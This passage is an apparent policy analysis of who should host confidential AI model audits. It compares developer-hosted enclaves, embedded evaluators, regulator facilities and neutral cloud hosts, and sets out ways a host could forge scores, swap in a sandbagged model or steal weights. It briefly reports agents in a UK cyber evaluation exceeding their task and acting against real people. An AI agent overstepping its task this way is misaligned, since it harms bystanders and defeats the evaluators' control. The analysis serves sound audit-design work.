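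Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a system that sends a user's request first to servers running in confidential virtual machines on AMD processors, then to TPUs in what Google calls a hardened platform. Google considers this platform's protections comparable to those of an ordinary enclave. Administrators can't open a command line on any of these machines, even in an emergency. The system discards the user's data at the end of the session, and relays run by outside companies hide the user's network address.

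Google also says that the machines resist physical data theft. It cites memory encryption, a component that controls which devices may read which parts of memory, and the guards and barriers around its data centers. But the guards work for Google, and memory encryption did not stop interposers on AMD's and Intel's servers. Google doesn't explain in its paper whether the encryption on its TPUs works differently.

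Google hired the security company NCC Group to review the system. According to *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025), ten consultants spent 100 person-days on the work, including 15 on the public summary. They reviewed the overall architecture, including the TPU platform, and looked closely at selected parts such as the encryption between servers and the log of approved software. The AMD-based enclave platform was out of scope, so the review didn't test the hardware boundary that matters most to an auditor who distrusts the host.

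The consultants reported 11 findings and rated three as medium risk, four as low and four as informational. Two of the medium-risk flaws would let an attacker exhaust a server's memory or other resources. The third was a timing attack that might let somebody at Google work out which user had sent a request. Google said it was fixing the first two, and that the large number of users already makes the timing attack difficult.

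In the passage most relevant to an audit, Anderson and colleagues conclude that Google has robustly limited the risk of users' data being exposed, unless "Google, as a whole organization, decides to" expose it. A central system named Borg Prime determines which servers count as genuine, and Google could make it approve a modified server that sends a copy of everything elsewhere. They add that whoever designs a processor can always build in a hidden way to extract data. Known methods of computing on encrypted data would avoid this, but they are millions to billions of times too slow for a modern AI model. The consultants consider Google's ability to extract data unavoidable, and say they know of no commercially reasonable protection that Google has left out.

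The review itself depended on Google's cooperation. At the time, only Google and auditors with access to its internal systems could check whether someone had compromised the software. The consultants lacked the permissions to test one privacy claim, that crashing programs don't leave a copy of their memory behind, so Google crashed the programs while the consultants watched over a shared screen. Google has said it will let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in later versions.

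Private AI Compute is a good defense against a rogue employee, and NCC Group says that is its purpose. Neither the design nor the review covers the auditor's worry that the company as a whole might want to cheat.

### Evaluators on the premises

A developer could also admit the auditor's own staff. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Both companies began doing so within two months, on rather different terms.

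Anthropic first named the consulting company Accenture, which it pays for the work. The two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

The second choice was more independent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had started giving access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* (2026) reported that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They may not see customer data, legally privileged documents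 or details of the models' architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can demand redactions in narrow categories set beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

Evaluators had much less freedom a few months earlier. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post about the results.

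The new arrangement soon produced METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much is missing, but they have to trust METR on the conclusions they can't check.

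OpenAI followed on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The last two study how models behave and what happens inside them. The assessors work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. METR is looking for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model learns from rewards. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo is sending six people for four months. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as an essential condition.

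UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI chooses which employees may talk to Apollo, although Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but it has agreed not to withhold information merely because it looks bad. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

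Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the four choices but says the terms don't meet Altman's promise of employee-level access. He hopes the pilots will be a step toward it. Judging by the published terms, he is right about the gap, because an employee can normally ask a colleague a question without first getting the colleague onto an approved list.

Even these agreements came at a tense time. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom said they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a repost of a CNBC story. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whichever account is correct, embedded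 evaluators depend on employees being willing to talk to them, and such a dispute makes employees less willing.

Evaluators on the premises might make a developer-hosted enclave safer, because they might hear rumors of a forged audit and the developer would have to hide the forgery from more people. But the access the two companies describe, to models, code, records and staff, would not normally reveal an interposer or a stolen attestation key.

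Embedding and double-blind evaluation also solve different problems. Embedding lets the auditor see more of the developer's secrets but does little to hide the auditor's own. Evaluators who work and run tests on the developer's systems have to trust the developer not to look, so they would still need an enclave or something like it for private test questions. Embedded staff could examine the training process while an enclave holds the few tests that must stay secret.

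Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions. So far, companies choose what access and resources to give evaluators and whether to use their findings, and no government body supervises the arrangement.

### Huawei's evaluation centre in Britain

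Britain has tried letting a company run the premises under government supervision. In 2010 the Chinese telecoms manufacturer Huawei opened its Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury under an agreement with the British government. British phone companies wanted to use Huawei's equipment, and the government wanted someone to check it for security flaws and back doors. Huawei paid for the centre and employed the staff, who needed high-level British security clearance and had access to Huawei's source code.

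In 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee criticized this as a form of self-policing. The government responded by creating an oversight board, which began work in 2014. A senior official from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, chaired the board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair. Other members came from government departments and the phone companies. The board reported to the National Security Adviser every year and had the accounting firm Ernst & Young check whether the centre was operating independently of Huawei's headquarters.

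The accountants found no major concerns about the centre's independence, and its staff showed that they were willing to criticize their employer by reporting a large number of flaws in its products. A developer that hosts an AI audit could copy most of this arrangement by paying for the site, letting the government vet the staff and accepting a board chaired by an official.

The board had much more trouble with the software. From 2018 it said in its annual reports that it could give only limited assurance that the risks from Huawei's equipment were under control. One important reason was that Huawei's build process was so disorderly that the centre often could not compile the source code into the same program that ran in British networks, so its engineers could spend months reading code without knowing whether it was in use. The government's cyber security experts blamed poor engineering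 and did not think the Chinese state had caused the defects, but the defects made verification just as difficult.

The Gemini pilot had a similar problem. The auditors could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get an identical file, and they could not read all of the serving code. Google's engineering is presumably far tidier than Huawei's was, and the private signing keys are a reasonable explanation for the mismatch. An oversight board would still have to report that it could not confirm what had run. A government would be wise to require builds that outsiders can reproduce before it copies the Huawei model for AI.

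Britain had two advantages over an auditor of an AI model. Huawei ran the evaluation centre, but the phone companies ran the equipment in their own networks, so they, rather than Huawei, could supply a copy of the program in use for comparison. A developer that hosts both the audit and the public service controls both the audited copy and the one in use. The phone companies could also buy from other manufacturers. In July 2020 the government told them to stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of that year and to remove what they had by the end of 2027. Its stated reason was new American sanctions, which would force Huawei to change its chip suppliers and make its products harder to assess. A regulator that could not verify a developer's enclave would need a comparable power, at least the right to reject the result and demand another host.

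## The case for a regulator's facility

The regulator could instead host the audit itself, by buying the servers, installing them in a government building and having the developer send its encrypted weights there. The developer could no longer open the machine, so it couldn't use an interposer to read the tests or change the score. A stolen attestation key wouldn't help the developer fool the regulator either, because the regulator knows which machine it switched on. The enclave would then mainly protect the developer.

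### What the regulator gains

Hosting the machine in a government building also makes hidden code, like Google's in the Gemini pilot, less dangerous. The regulator can disconnect the machine from outside networks during the tests so that hidden code can't send the prompts to the developer. The regulator would need a connection only for the key release, and would have to check whatever leaves the building afterward.

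Government tests can contain more sensitive information than private ones. State-backed evaluators can draw on national security information, according to *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* by Britain's AI Security Institute. Working out how a model might help someone build a weapon often requires highly sensitive details about the methods and the people who might use them. The institute wants guarantees that companies won't log its tests, but an outsider can hardly check whether companies comply. A government would probably not send a classified question to a company's ordinary servers.

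A regulator with its own copy of the weights could also repeat a test at any time. The institute suggests retesting when outsiders find new ways to draw out a model's abilities, but by then the developer may have changed or withdrawn the model. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue that independent replication requires stable access to a model after newer versions replace it. They mention that Apollo Research and the British institute had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

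A tester can easily lose access to models, as Britain's AI Security Institute found in September 2026 when Anthropic didn't let it test Mythos 5.1, a restricted model launched that month. Three weeks later, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from the institute until American officials had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*, which cites Politico. By October the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, AI minister Kanishka Narayan says that a country reliant on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

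Custody of model weights would have helped Britain only a little. The institute could have kept testing every model already in its building, but the dispute was about new ones. To test those, a regulator needs the developer's consent or a legal power to compel access.

### Most testers ask for less than custody

Government testers have mostly asked for access to models rather than for the weights. The AI Security Institute wants a "helpful-only" version of each model (one not trained to refuse harmful requests), the ability to switch off other safeguards, and an interface for fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). A developer can provide all of this from its own servers.

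The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models from five major labs* reported in May 2026 that CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations and that its new agreements allow testing in classified environments. That could mean testing on a government machine that holds the weights or through a secure connection to the developer's machine, but the article doesn't specify which.

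In Europe, the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining it. Charnock and colleagues propose defining it with three levels of access. The highest level lets evaluators examine a model's internal workings and fine-tune it, but they note that an interface can offer some of these methods without exposing the weights. If so, the EU AI Office, which supervises the developers of such models, could ask for deep access without running a data center.

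Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, prefer to send evaluators to the developer because they consider on-site evaluation the most secure format, with sensitive material less likely to leak. They also want an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency to organize it, since governments may otherwise treat foreign inspectors as spies. Charnock and colleagues recommend borrowing secure rooms, escorts and staff screening from other industries, and these measures also suit a visit to the company better than a transfer of its weights.

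### Frontier models on government machines

At least one government site runs a frontier developer's model on its own computer, though for research rather than an audit. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025), which designs American nuclear weapons, announced in August 2025 that its supercomputer Venado was running OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on a classified network. Venado has 2,560 NVIDIA chips, each combining a CPU with a GPU, and researchers at two other nuclear laboratories share it. The Los Alamos director calls Venado "a government computing resource" in the version of the announcement published by NNSA (2025), the agency that oversees all three laboratories.

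OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* had announced the plan to install the model with Microsoft's help. The weights are almost certainly on Venado, because a computer on a classified network can't rely on OpenAI's public servers. The laboratory and NNSA don't say in their announcements how OpenAI protects the weights or whether an enclave is involved.

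Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, says that Anthropic was the first frontier company to deploy models on the government's classified networks and at the National Laboratories. The government may not own the hardware that holds the weights, since a cloud company can own and run a classified network's servers.

Nothing similar is publicly known about the British institute or CAISI, and their budgets are modest for the job. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* puts the British institute's government backing at £360 million and CAISI's 2026 funding at about $10 million. CAISI has to pay its staff from that before it can buy servers. An American regulator without a cluster might have to borrow one from a body like Los Alamos, which has uses for AI models besides auditing them.

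### What a developer could demand first

Once the weights are in a government building, the regulator, as host, could extract them. A developer deciding whether to send them could start with *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND that defines five security levels. The lowest is meant to stop amateur hackers. The top two, SL4 and SL5, are meant to stop highly sophisticated attackers, including nation-states, and RAND recommends them for models with dangerous capabilities, according to a summary by Irregular, an AI security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

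Irregular, then named Pattern Labs, worked out with Anthropic what these levels mean for a model running in an enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) lists three of RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5:

- The enclave has protections against physical attack.
- The enclave itself generates and stores the key that encrypts the weights.
- The parties fix, audit and sign the enclave's code in advance, and the audit confirms that the code doesn't leak the weights.

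Current server chips from Intel and AMD only partly meet the first requirement, because they don't resist interposers. A developer that applied RAND's standard strictly could therefore refuse to send its most dangerous models. SL5 is also an odd standard for a machine owned by the American government, because it is supposed to withstand the world's most capable states, and the United States is one of them.

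The second requirement concerns where the decryption key is kept. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the key server, the system that stores the key and controls when it is used. Their comparison is meant for cloud services, but it also applies to an audit that a regulator hosts.

| Location of the key server | Advantage | Problem in a regulator's building |
|---|---|---|
| The host's own key service | Easiest to set up | The regulator could change the access rules and decrypt the weights |
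| A machine the developer controls | The developer can refuse or record each request | The regulator has to ask before it repeats a test |
| Inside the enclave | The key never leaves the enclave | The key sits in hardware that the regulator can open |

The first option is unacceptable to a developer that distrusts the host. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that the host of a key server protected only by software rules can decrypt the weights if it also obtains the encrypted copy.

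Under the second option, the developer can keep the key server offline and connect it only for an agreed audit. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest this for particularly risky models. But the regulator then needs the developer's permission to repeat a test, and so loses one of the main benefits of hosting the hardware.

Meeting RAND's requirement effectively means choosing the third option. That option would let the regulator rerun tests on its own, provided the enclave keeps running. Some current enclaves have no permanent storage that is safe for a key, so the key would exist only in memory and a power cut would erase it. The regulator would then have to ask the developer for the weights again.

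A developer could also demand that both sides be able to read the enclave's source code and that neither control the build alone, because the builder could insert a function that copies the weights or the tests. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend builds that each party can repeat and compare. They also warn that an attacker may start an old version of the enclave with a known flaw, so the key server must stop accepting retired versions. At SL5, RAND recommends a team of experts who search for undiscovered flaws, and a developer could insist that its own team also examine the regulator's machine.

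These measures work well against hackers and careless administrators, but none of them stops a host that attaches an interposer after the enclave has received the key.

### A second place to steal from

Foreign intelligence services would also have a new target. Tlaie and Farrell describe a state that breaks into the evaluator's systems through unknown software flaws, then steals the weights or manipulates the evaluation. They rate this as an attack by the most capable kind of adversary. They also consider less capable adversaries, such as a disgruntled contractor who leaks material from inside the evaluation.

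A government site may well be harder to break into than a company's data center, especially if it already protects nuclear secrets. Putting a copy of the model's weights there still raises the total risk of theft, because the developer keeps its own copy. Suppose thieves have a 2% chance of stealing the weights from the developer in a given year and an independent 1% chance of stealing them from the government. The chance that they steal them from at least one site is 1 − 0.98 × 0.99, or about 3%. If the government site holds models from five developers, one successful break-in could expose all five.

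Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief can also store encrypted copies of the model for years and decrypt them if someone later leaks the key or breaks the encryption.

Britain's AI Security Institute hires specialists to test its security by attacking its systems, uses code names for companies and test exercises, and restricts information to named groups of staff. Even so, in August 2026 it reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had gone beyond their task and used their internet access to act against real people. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened internet controls and began monitoring evaluations in real time. It resumed most work around the start of October.

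Nobody stole weights in that incident, and private developers had similar failures in 2026. But the institute had to rebuild some of its controls while it was only testing models, so a developer could reasonably ask for a longer record of safe operation before entrusting the institute with weights.

### One state with everyone's models

A state that hosted every leading model could copy them and use them for its own purposes. The copies might be more useful to an army or an intelligence agency than the public versions, since testers ask for models with their safeguards removed and often receive them before release. The AI Security Institute acknowledges that evaluators' work may produce systems more dangerous than the originals. One government building could end up with unreleased models from every major company, none of which would refuse to help with a cyberattack or mass surveillance.

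Anthropic forbids using its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk in March 2026 after it refused to relax its safeguards on autonomous weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The dispute shows that parts of a state may want a model without its maker's restrictions, though nothing suggests that the American government has misused a model it received for testing.

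In the same dispute, Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it has no visibility into its technology and no "kill switch" once the government deploys it on classified systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Gulf News' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026) explains that the company was answering the government's claims about its control over military systems, so it had a reason to stress how little control it has. Still, if the statement is accurate, a developer probably wouldn't notice the government using a copy of its model for something other than the audit.

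In practice, little separates a civilian regulator from intelligence agencies and the military, which weakens any assurance it might give that they would never get the weights. The British institute recruits partly from intelligence agencies and works with them. In the United States, security officials gained influence over model testing in June 2026, and officials including the National Cyber Director told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. If a government can change what its testing agency does in a few weeks, it can also change how the machines hosted by that agency are used.

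The objection has limits, because a powerful state can get hold of a model without an audit, by buying one, compelling access by law or stealing one. The American government already runs commercial models on classified networks, so hosting audits would mainly give it newer and less restricted versions. But for Britain, which has no major developer of its own, an audit copy could be the government's first frontier model. The danger also grows with the number of models and how long they stay, so one test of one model is much easier to defend than a permanent collection.

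### Which promises an outsider can check

Governments could promise to destroy the weights after each test. The developer could inspect the enclave's code beforehand to confirm that it deletes the key, and its staff could watch someone shred the disks. Neither step would prove that the host hadn't made a copy earlier. A developer that runs the key server would also have a log of every authorized release of the key. The log wouldn't show what happened to the key afterward, so a host that extracted it during the first audit could decrypt the weights for years without another entry appearing.

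Parliament could also make it a crime to use the weights for anything except testing. Anyone could read the law to see whether it covers intelligence agencies, though not whether officials obey it. The American arrangements have no such public text. CAISI's agreements with developers are voluntary, and as of May 2026 no law had given CAISI permanent standing. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not released the voluntary testing framework it finalized in August.

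Courts can enforce such a law if someone brings them evidence. Anthropic took its dispute to two courts, and a judge in California suspended the supply chain designation while the court in Washington declined to. That dispute was over a decision the Pentagon had announced. A secret copy of the weights would be much harder to litigate because the developer might never learn of it.

Lawmakers can ask questions without waiting for evidence. The British institute's director wrote to the chair of a House of Commons committee to say which recent models his staff had and hadn't tested. A committee with security clearance could go further by visiting the site, reading its logs and questioning technicians in private. In Washington, lawmakers criticized the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy in August while officials worked with companies on confidential safety measures (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models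 break free, White House works with firms on secret safety measures*). Such oversight makes misuse riskier for officials, especially if staff can report it safely. The developer and the public would still have to trust the committee's account of what it found.

### The developer still supplies the model

Controlling the building doesn't guarantee that the regulator tests the right model. A developer could submit a version trained to do badly on questions about weapons, then sell a more capable one. Tlaie and Farrell warn about such substitutions and propose checking a digital signature or hash of the model before the evaluation and recording submissions in a log that nobody can secretly rewrite. These measures would prove that the model didn't change between submission and testing, but the regulator also needs to know whether the developer's customers are using the same model.

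A published fingerprint of the weights could link the audited model to the one served to the public, as in the Cambridge protocol, where the enclaves that serve the public stop if their model doesn't match the audited one. However, those enclaves would be in the data center of the developer or its cloud provider. A developer able to forge the enclaves' attestation reports could claim to serve the audited model while serving another, even if the audit itself took place in a government building.

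Fingerprints can also differ for innocent reasons. Compressing the weights to save money or making even the smallest update changes the fingerprint. The regulator would have to decide each time whether to test again. A matching fingerprint covers only the weights, not the filters or hidden instructions the developer adds around them.

The helpful-only version is an even harder case, because it differs from the public model by design. Even if a regulator matched the public version's fingerprint, it would still have to trust the developer's claim that the helpful-only version came from the same model. The AI Security Institute has also considered doing most of its testing on earlier "proxy" models that resemble the final one, but it says that how to define this resemblance is an open scientific question.

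A regulator that holds the audited weights could also check whether the public service runs the same model. It could pose as an ordinary customer, send the same harmless prompts to the service and to its own copy many times, and compare the answers statistically. The developer couldn't easily tell these prompts from normal traffic. A large difference would justify an investigation, although filters and hidden instructions could also cause such a difference. A small difference might come only from the two sites' hardware, and a developer could hide a swap by training the substitute to answer everyday questions as the audited model does.

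## The case for a neutral third party

A third party with nothing to gain from opening the machine could host it instead, as Imamura, who works at the Japanese enclave company Acompany, recommends. Imamura argues that since the TEE.fail attack, nobody with a reason to cheat should have physical access to an enclave, even though in theory it shouldn't matter who runs one.

Imamura favors neutral cloud companies because they guard their data centers closely and often keep the locations secret, so an interested outsider would have trouble reaching the machine. But Imamura doesn't examine whether any cloud company is neutral.

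### Making a physical attack a burglary again

If an unconnected cloud company hosts the audit, a developer that wants to attach an interposer or an auditor that wants the weights has to bribe a technician or break in, and the cloud company has good reason to stop them. A physical attack is then a crime against the owner of the building, and locks, guards and cameras are good at preventing such crimes.

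A neutral host also makes a forgery harder to keep secret. A developer that hosts its own audit, as Google did in the Gemini pilot, can keep a forgery secret within one company. With an outside host, the developer would need help from people it can't promote or fire, and any of them could report the forgery. The auditor still has to know that the machine is in the neutral company's building, and Data Center Execution Assurance is a proposal for verifying this.

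The host has to stay neutral for a long time. Under Imamura's scheme, a developer can reuse the certificate from a single audit every time it deploys the same model. If the chip maker discovers a flaw and revokes the affected version of its platform, the old certificates stop passing checks and somebody has to rerun the audit on a repaired machine. By then, a host that was neutral at the first audit may have bought shares in the developer.

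### One building with both secrets

A neutral host has the same physical control over the machine as any other host, including the ability to unplug it. It also has more to steal, because it starts with neither the weights nor the tests. It could also sell a false score, raising it to please the developer or lowering it to please a competitor.

A cautious auditor now needs a trusted third party as well as an enclave, because an interposer can defeat the enclave. Enclaves were supposed to make trust in such a party unnecessary. *TRUCE* (2024), a paper on keeping test questions private, compares two arrangements. In one, a trusted third party runs the test on its own computers, and everybody relies on it to keep the weights private and the test questions out of the model's training data. In the other, an enclave on Microsoft's, Google's or Amazon's cloud provides much of that protection.

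An enclave is still worth using when a neutral third party hosts the hardware. On an ordinary server, a curious administrator could copy the files in a few minutes. To copy them from an enclave, the host would have to plan an attack and buy equipment for it, and could hardly claim afterward that it was an accident. But only the host's motives and fear of discovery stop it from trying.

### When cheating would pay

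Let G be the host's gain from cheating, p the chance that somebody discovers it, and L the host's loss if they do. Cheating pays if

G > p × L.

Dividing by L gives the chance of discovery at which cheating stops paying, which is G/L.

This example uses four imaginary hosts for the audit of a developer worth $500 billion. All the numbers are invented. A good result would raise the developer's value by 2%, or $10 billion, and the chance of discovery is 1%.

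- The first host is a large cloud company with no connection to the developer. It has no reason of its own to cheat, so the developer offers it a bribe of $50 million. Discovery would cost it $20 billion in lost customers and fines.
- The second is a similar cloud company that owns 15% of the developer. It gains $1.5 billion from the good result without any bribe. Discovery would cost it the same $20 billion, plus $15 billion on its shares if the scandal cut the developer's value by a fifth.
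- The third owns no shares but earns $4 billion a year by renting computers to the developer. A bad result would cost it a tenth of one year's profit, or $400 million. Discovery would cost it $20 billion and a year's profit from the contract.
- The fourth is a small specialist company worth $100 million, and the developer offers it the same $50 million bribe. It can't lose more than it is worth.

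| Imaginary host | Gain (G) | Loss if discovered (L) | Expected loss at p = 1% | Does cheating pay? | Chance of discovery that deters it (G/L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconnected cloud | $50 million | $20 billion | $200 million | No | 0.25% |
| Cloud with 15% of the developer | $1.5 billion | $35 billion | $350 million | Yes | 4.3% |
| Cloud with a large contract | $400 million | $24 billion | $240 million | Yes | 1.7% |
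| Small specialist | $50 million | $100 million | $1 million | Yes | 50% |

The model leaves out honesty and the threat of prison, which executives can't pass on to shareholders, so it probably exaggerates the danger. But it shows that a contract can matter as much as shares, and that a small company may be neutral and still cheap to corrupt.

The answer also depends heavily on p, the chance of discovery. If p is 0.1%, the unconnected cloud's expected loss falls to $20 million, and even it would profit from taking the bribe. Since a physical attack may leave no trace, discovery would depend mostly on someone talking. The auditor could raise p by repeating the audit at a second, unrelated host, because a forged score would probably differ from a genuine one, but this would also create a second place from which to steal the weights and tests.

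### What the cloud companies own

The three largest cloud companies are all closer to the second and third rows than to the first. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft ended up with about 27% of the company, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The next month, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic promised to spend $30 billion on Microsoft's cloud.

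Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by the end of 2024, and in February 2026 it agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Google owned about 14% of Anthropic, according to court documents reported in March 2025, though that share changes with each funding round. Google also rents processors to Anthropic.

Google's shares in Anthropic came without voting rights or a board seat, which limits Google's influence over Anthropic. But the gain in the calculation above comes from the value of the shares, which rises with a good audit result with or without voting rights.

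All three also build their own models, so they compete with other developers. Microsoft could profit from a good score for OpenAI, but if it hosted an audit of a Google model, it could profit from a bad score or from a copy of the weights. For an audit of any leading American developer, it is hard to name a giant cloud company that doesn't own part of the developer, supply it or compete with it. Even Oracle, which has no leading model, reportedly has a contract to supply OpenAI with about $300 billion of computing over roughly five years.

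Changing the host doesn't remove every such interest. NVIDIA certifies the attestation keys of the GPUs in most of these data centers, and in November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic.

A developer may not mind if its shareholders host the audit. Anthropic already runs its models on machines owned by Amazon and Google, which both hold shares in it, so an audit there would hardly add to the risk of theft. The auditor would have more reason to object, because the developer's shareholders would be handling its tests and the score. A smaller cloud company with no models of its own and no shares in a developer would suit the auditor better, but it would also have less to lose if it cheated.

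### The 2024 pilot ran on Microsoft's cloud

The first trial of an enclave-based audit by a developer and a government institute used a commercial cloud. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute ran it on Microsoft Azure, with an NVIDIA H100 and an AMD processor that used SEV-SNP. Anthropic and the institute each kept a separate cluster of computers for its own material. As in the later Gemini pilot, a researcher could write the test code using mock versions of the material, and both sides approved the code before sending their material to the enclave.

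The host's location did not slow the audit. With everybody on one call, agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which moving the files, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) gives a looser figure of under two hours for running the evaluation.

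The pilot shows that a government institute and a developer can agree to use a third company's machine, in this case Microsoft's. It provides little evidence about whether they would trust Microsoft with real secrets, because the model (GPT-2) and the test data (five rows from a set of biology questions named CAMEL-bio) were stand-ins for confidential material.

Trask and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody needs to trust the cloud provider or the holder of the cloud account, so any party could host the enclave. Since TEE.fail, it is no longer safe to assume this about the provider. Microsoft was the cloud provider and also ran one of the two services that checked the attestation, while NVIDIA ran the other. The write-up doesn't say who held the Azure account and so would have launched the enclave.

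Microsoft was an odd choice for a neutral host even in 2024, when it was the main backer of OpenAI, Anthropic's rival, and might have liked to see Anthropic's weights. A year later it was becoming an investor in Anthropic and would have preferred a good score. By the end of 2025, an auditor that had checked Microsoft's interests only once, at the time of the pilot, would still have been guarding against Microsoft looking at the weights when it should have been guarding against Microsoft inflating the score.

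### Oracle's work for TikTok

Oracle has several years of experience hosting and inspecting another company's secret code. American officials feared that China's government could use TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, to obtain Americans' data or influence what they watched. TikTok responded with Project Texas, a plan that it said had cost about $1.5 billion. In June 2022 it announced that it was sending all its American traffic through Oracle's cloud, and Oracle later began to review TikTok's source code. Under the plan, Oracle would also compile the app from the reviewed code and deliver it to the app stores.

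Having the inspector build the program addresses the problem that troubled Huawei's evaluation centre in Britain, that of confirming that the program in use matches the code the inspector read. An AI audit could likewise have an outside party build the enclave's software. That party should not also be the host, or one company would control both the software and the machine.

The amount of code was a bigger obstacle. The Justice Department told a federal appeals court in 2024 that TikTok had about two billion lines of code, and that Oracle estimated a review would take three years. Officials had already decided that the plan did not go far enough. Congress passed a law in April 2024 requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or lose access to the country, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025.

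In June 2024 Oracle warned investors that its revenue and profits would suffer if it could no longer serve TikTok. In January 2026 a new joint venture took over much of TikTok's American operation, and Oracle received a 15% stake in the venture. Oracle was also to check that the venture followed its security terms, so it became part-owner of the business it inspects.

The host of an enclave has an easier job, since it doesn't need to read or understand anything inside. But it too could start as a supplier and later buy a stake in the company it supplies. The audit contract could require the host to disclose its shares in AI developers and its sales to them, and forbid it from buying a stake in the audited company for some years afterward. Given the investments described above, the largest cloud companies might be unable to sign such a contract.

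### What governments can order a host to do

A company with no stake in an audit still has to obey the law. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a suitable order can make an American provider hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad. In June 2025, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without French approval.

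An honest host of an enclave could hand over only encrypted data. Whether a government could order the host to attack its own machine is a harder legal question. In 2016 the FBI asked a court to make Apple write software that would help unlock a suspect's iPhone, then withdrew after finding another way in, so the court never settled the matter. In early 2025, according to press reports, Britain secretly ordered Apple to provide access to users' encrypted backups, and Apple withdrew the encryption feature there. These cases show that governments ask for similar help, but they don't establish that a government could force a cloud company to install an interposer.

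Such an order would change every term of the inequality. The host would avoid a penalty by cheating, the government would help hide the attack, and if the attack were discovered, the host could tell its customers that it had no choice.

The risk depends on whose secrets are in the machine. If the EU AI Office tested an American model on an American company's cloud, American authorities might be able to obtain the European tests. The audit would matter less for their access to the weights, which are usually in the United States already. Moving the machine to another country can expose it to a second government without putting it out of the first one's reach. elsiejang1, in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, describes an American policy of placing chips and data centers in partner countries under American cloud companies, and warns of threats there from local employees, data center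 operators and state actors.

### Specialist enclave companies

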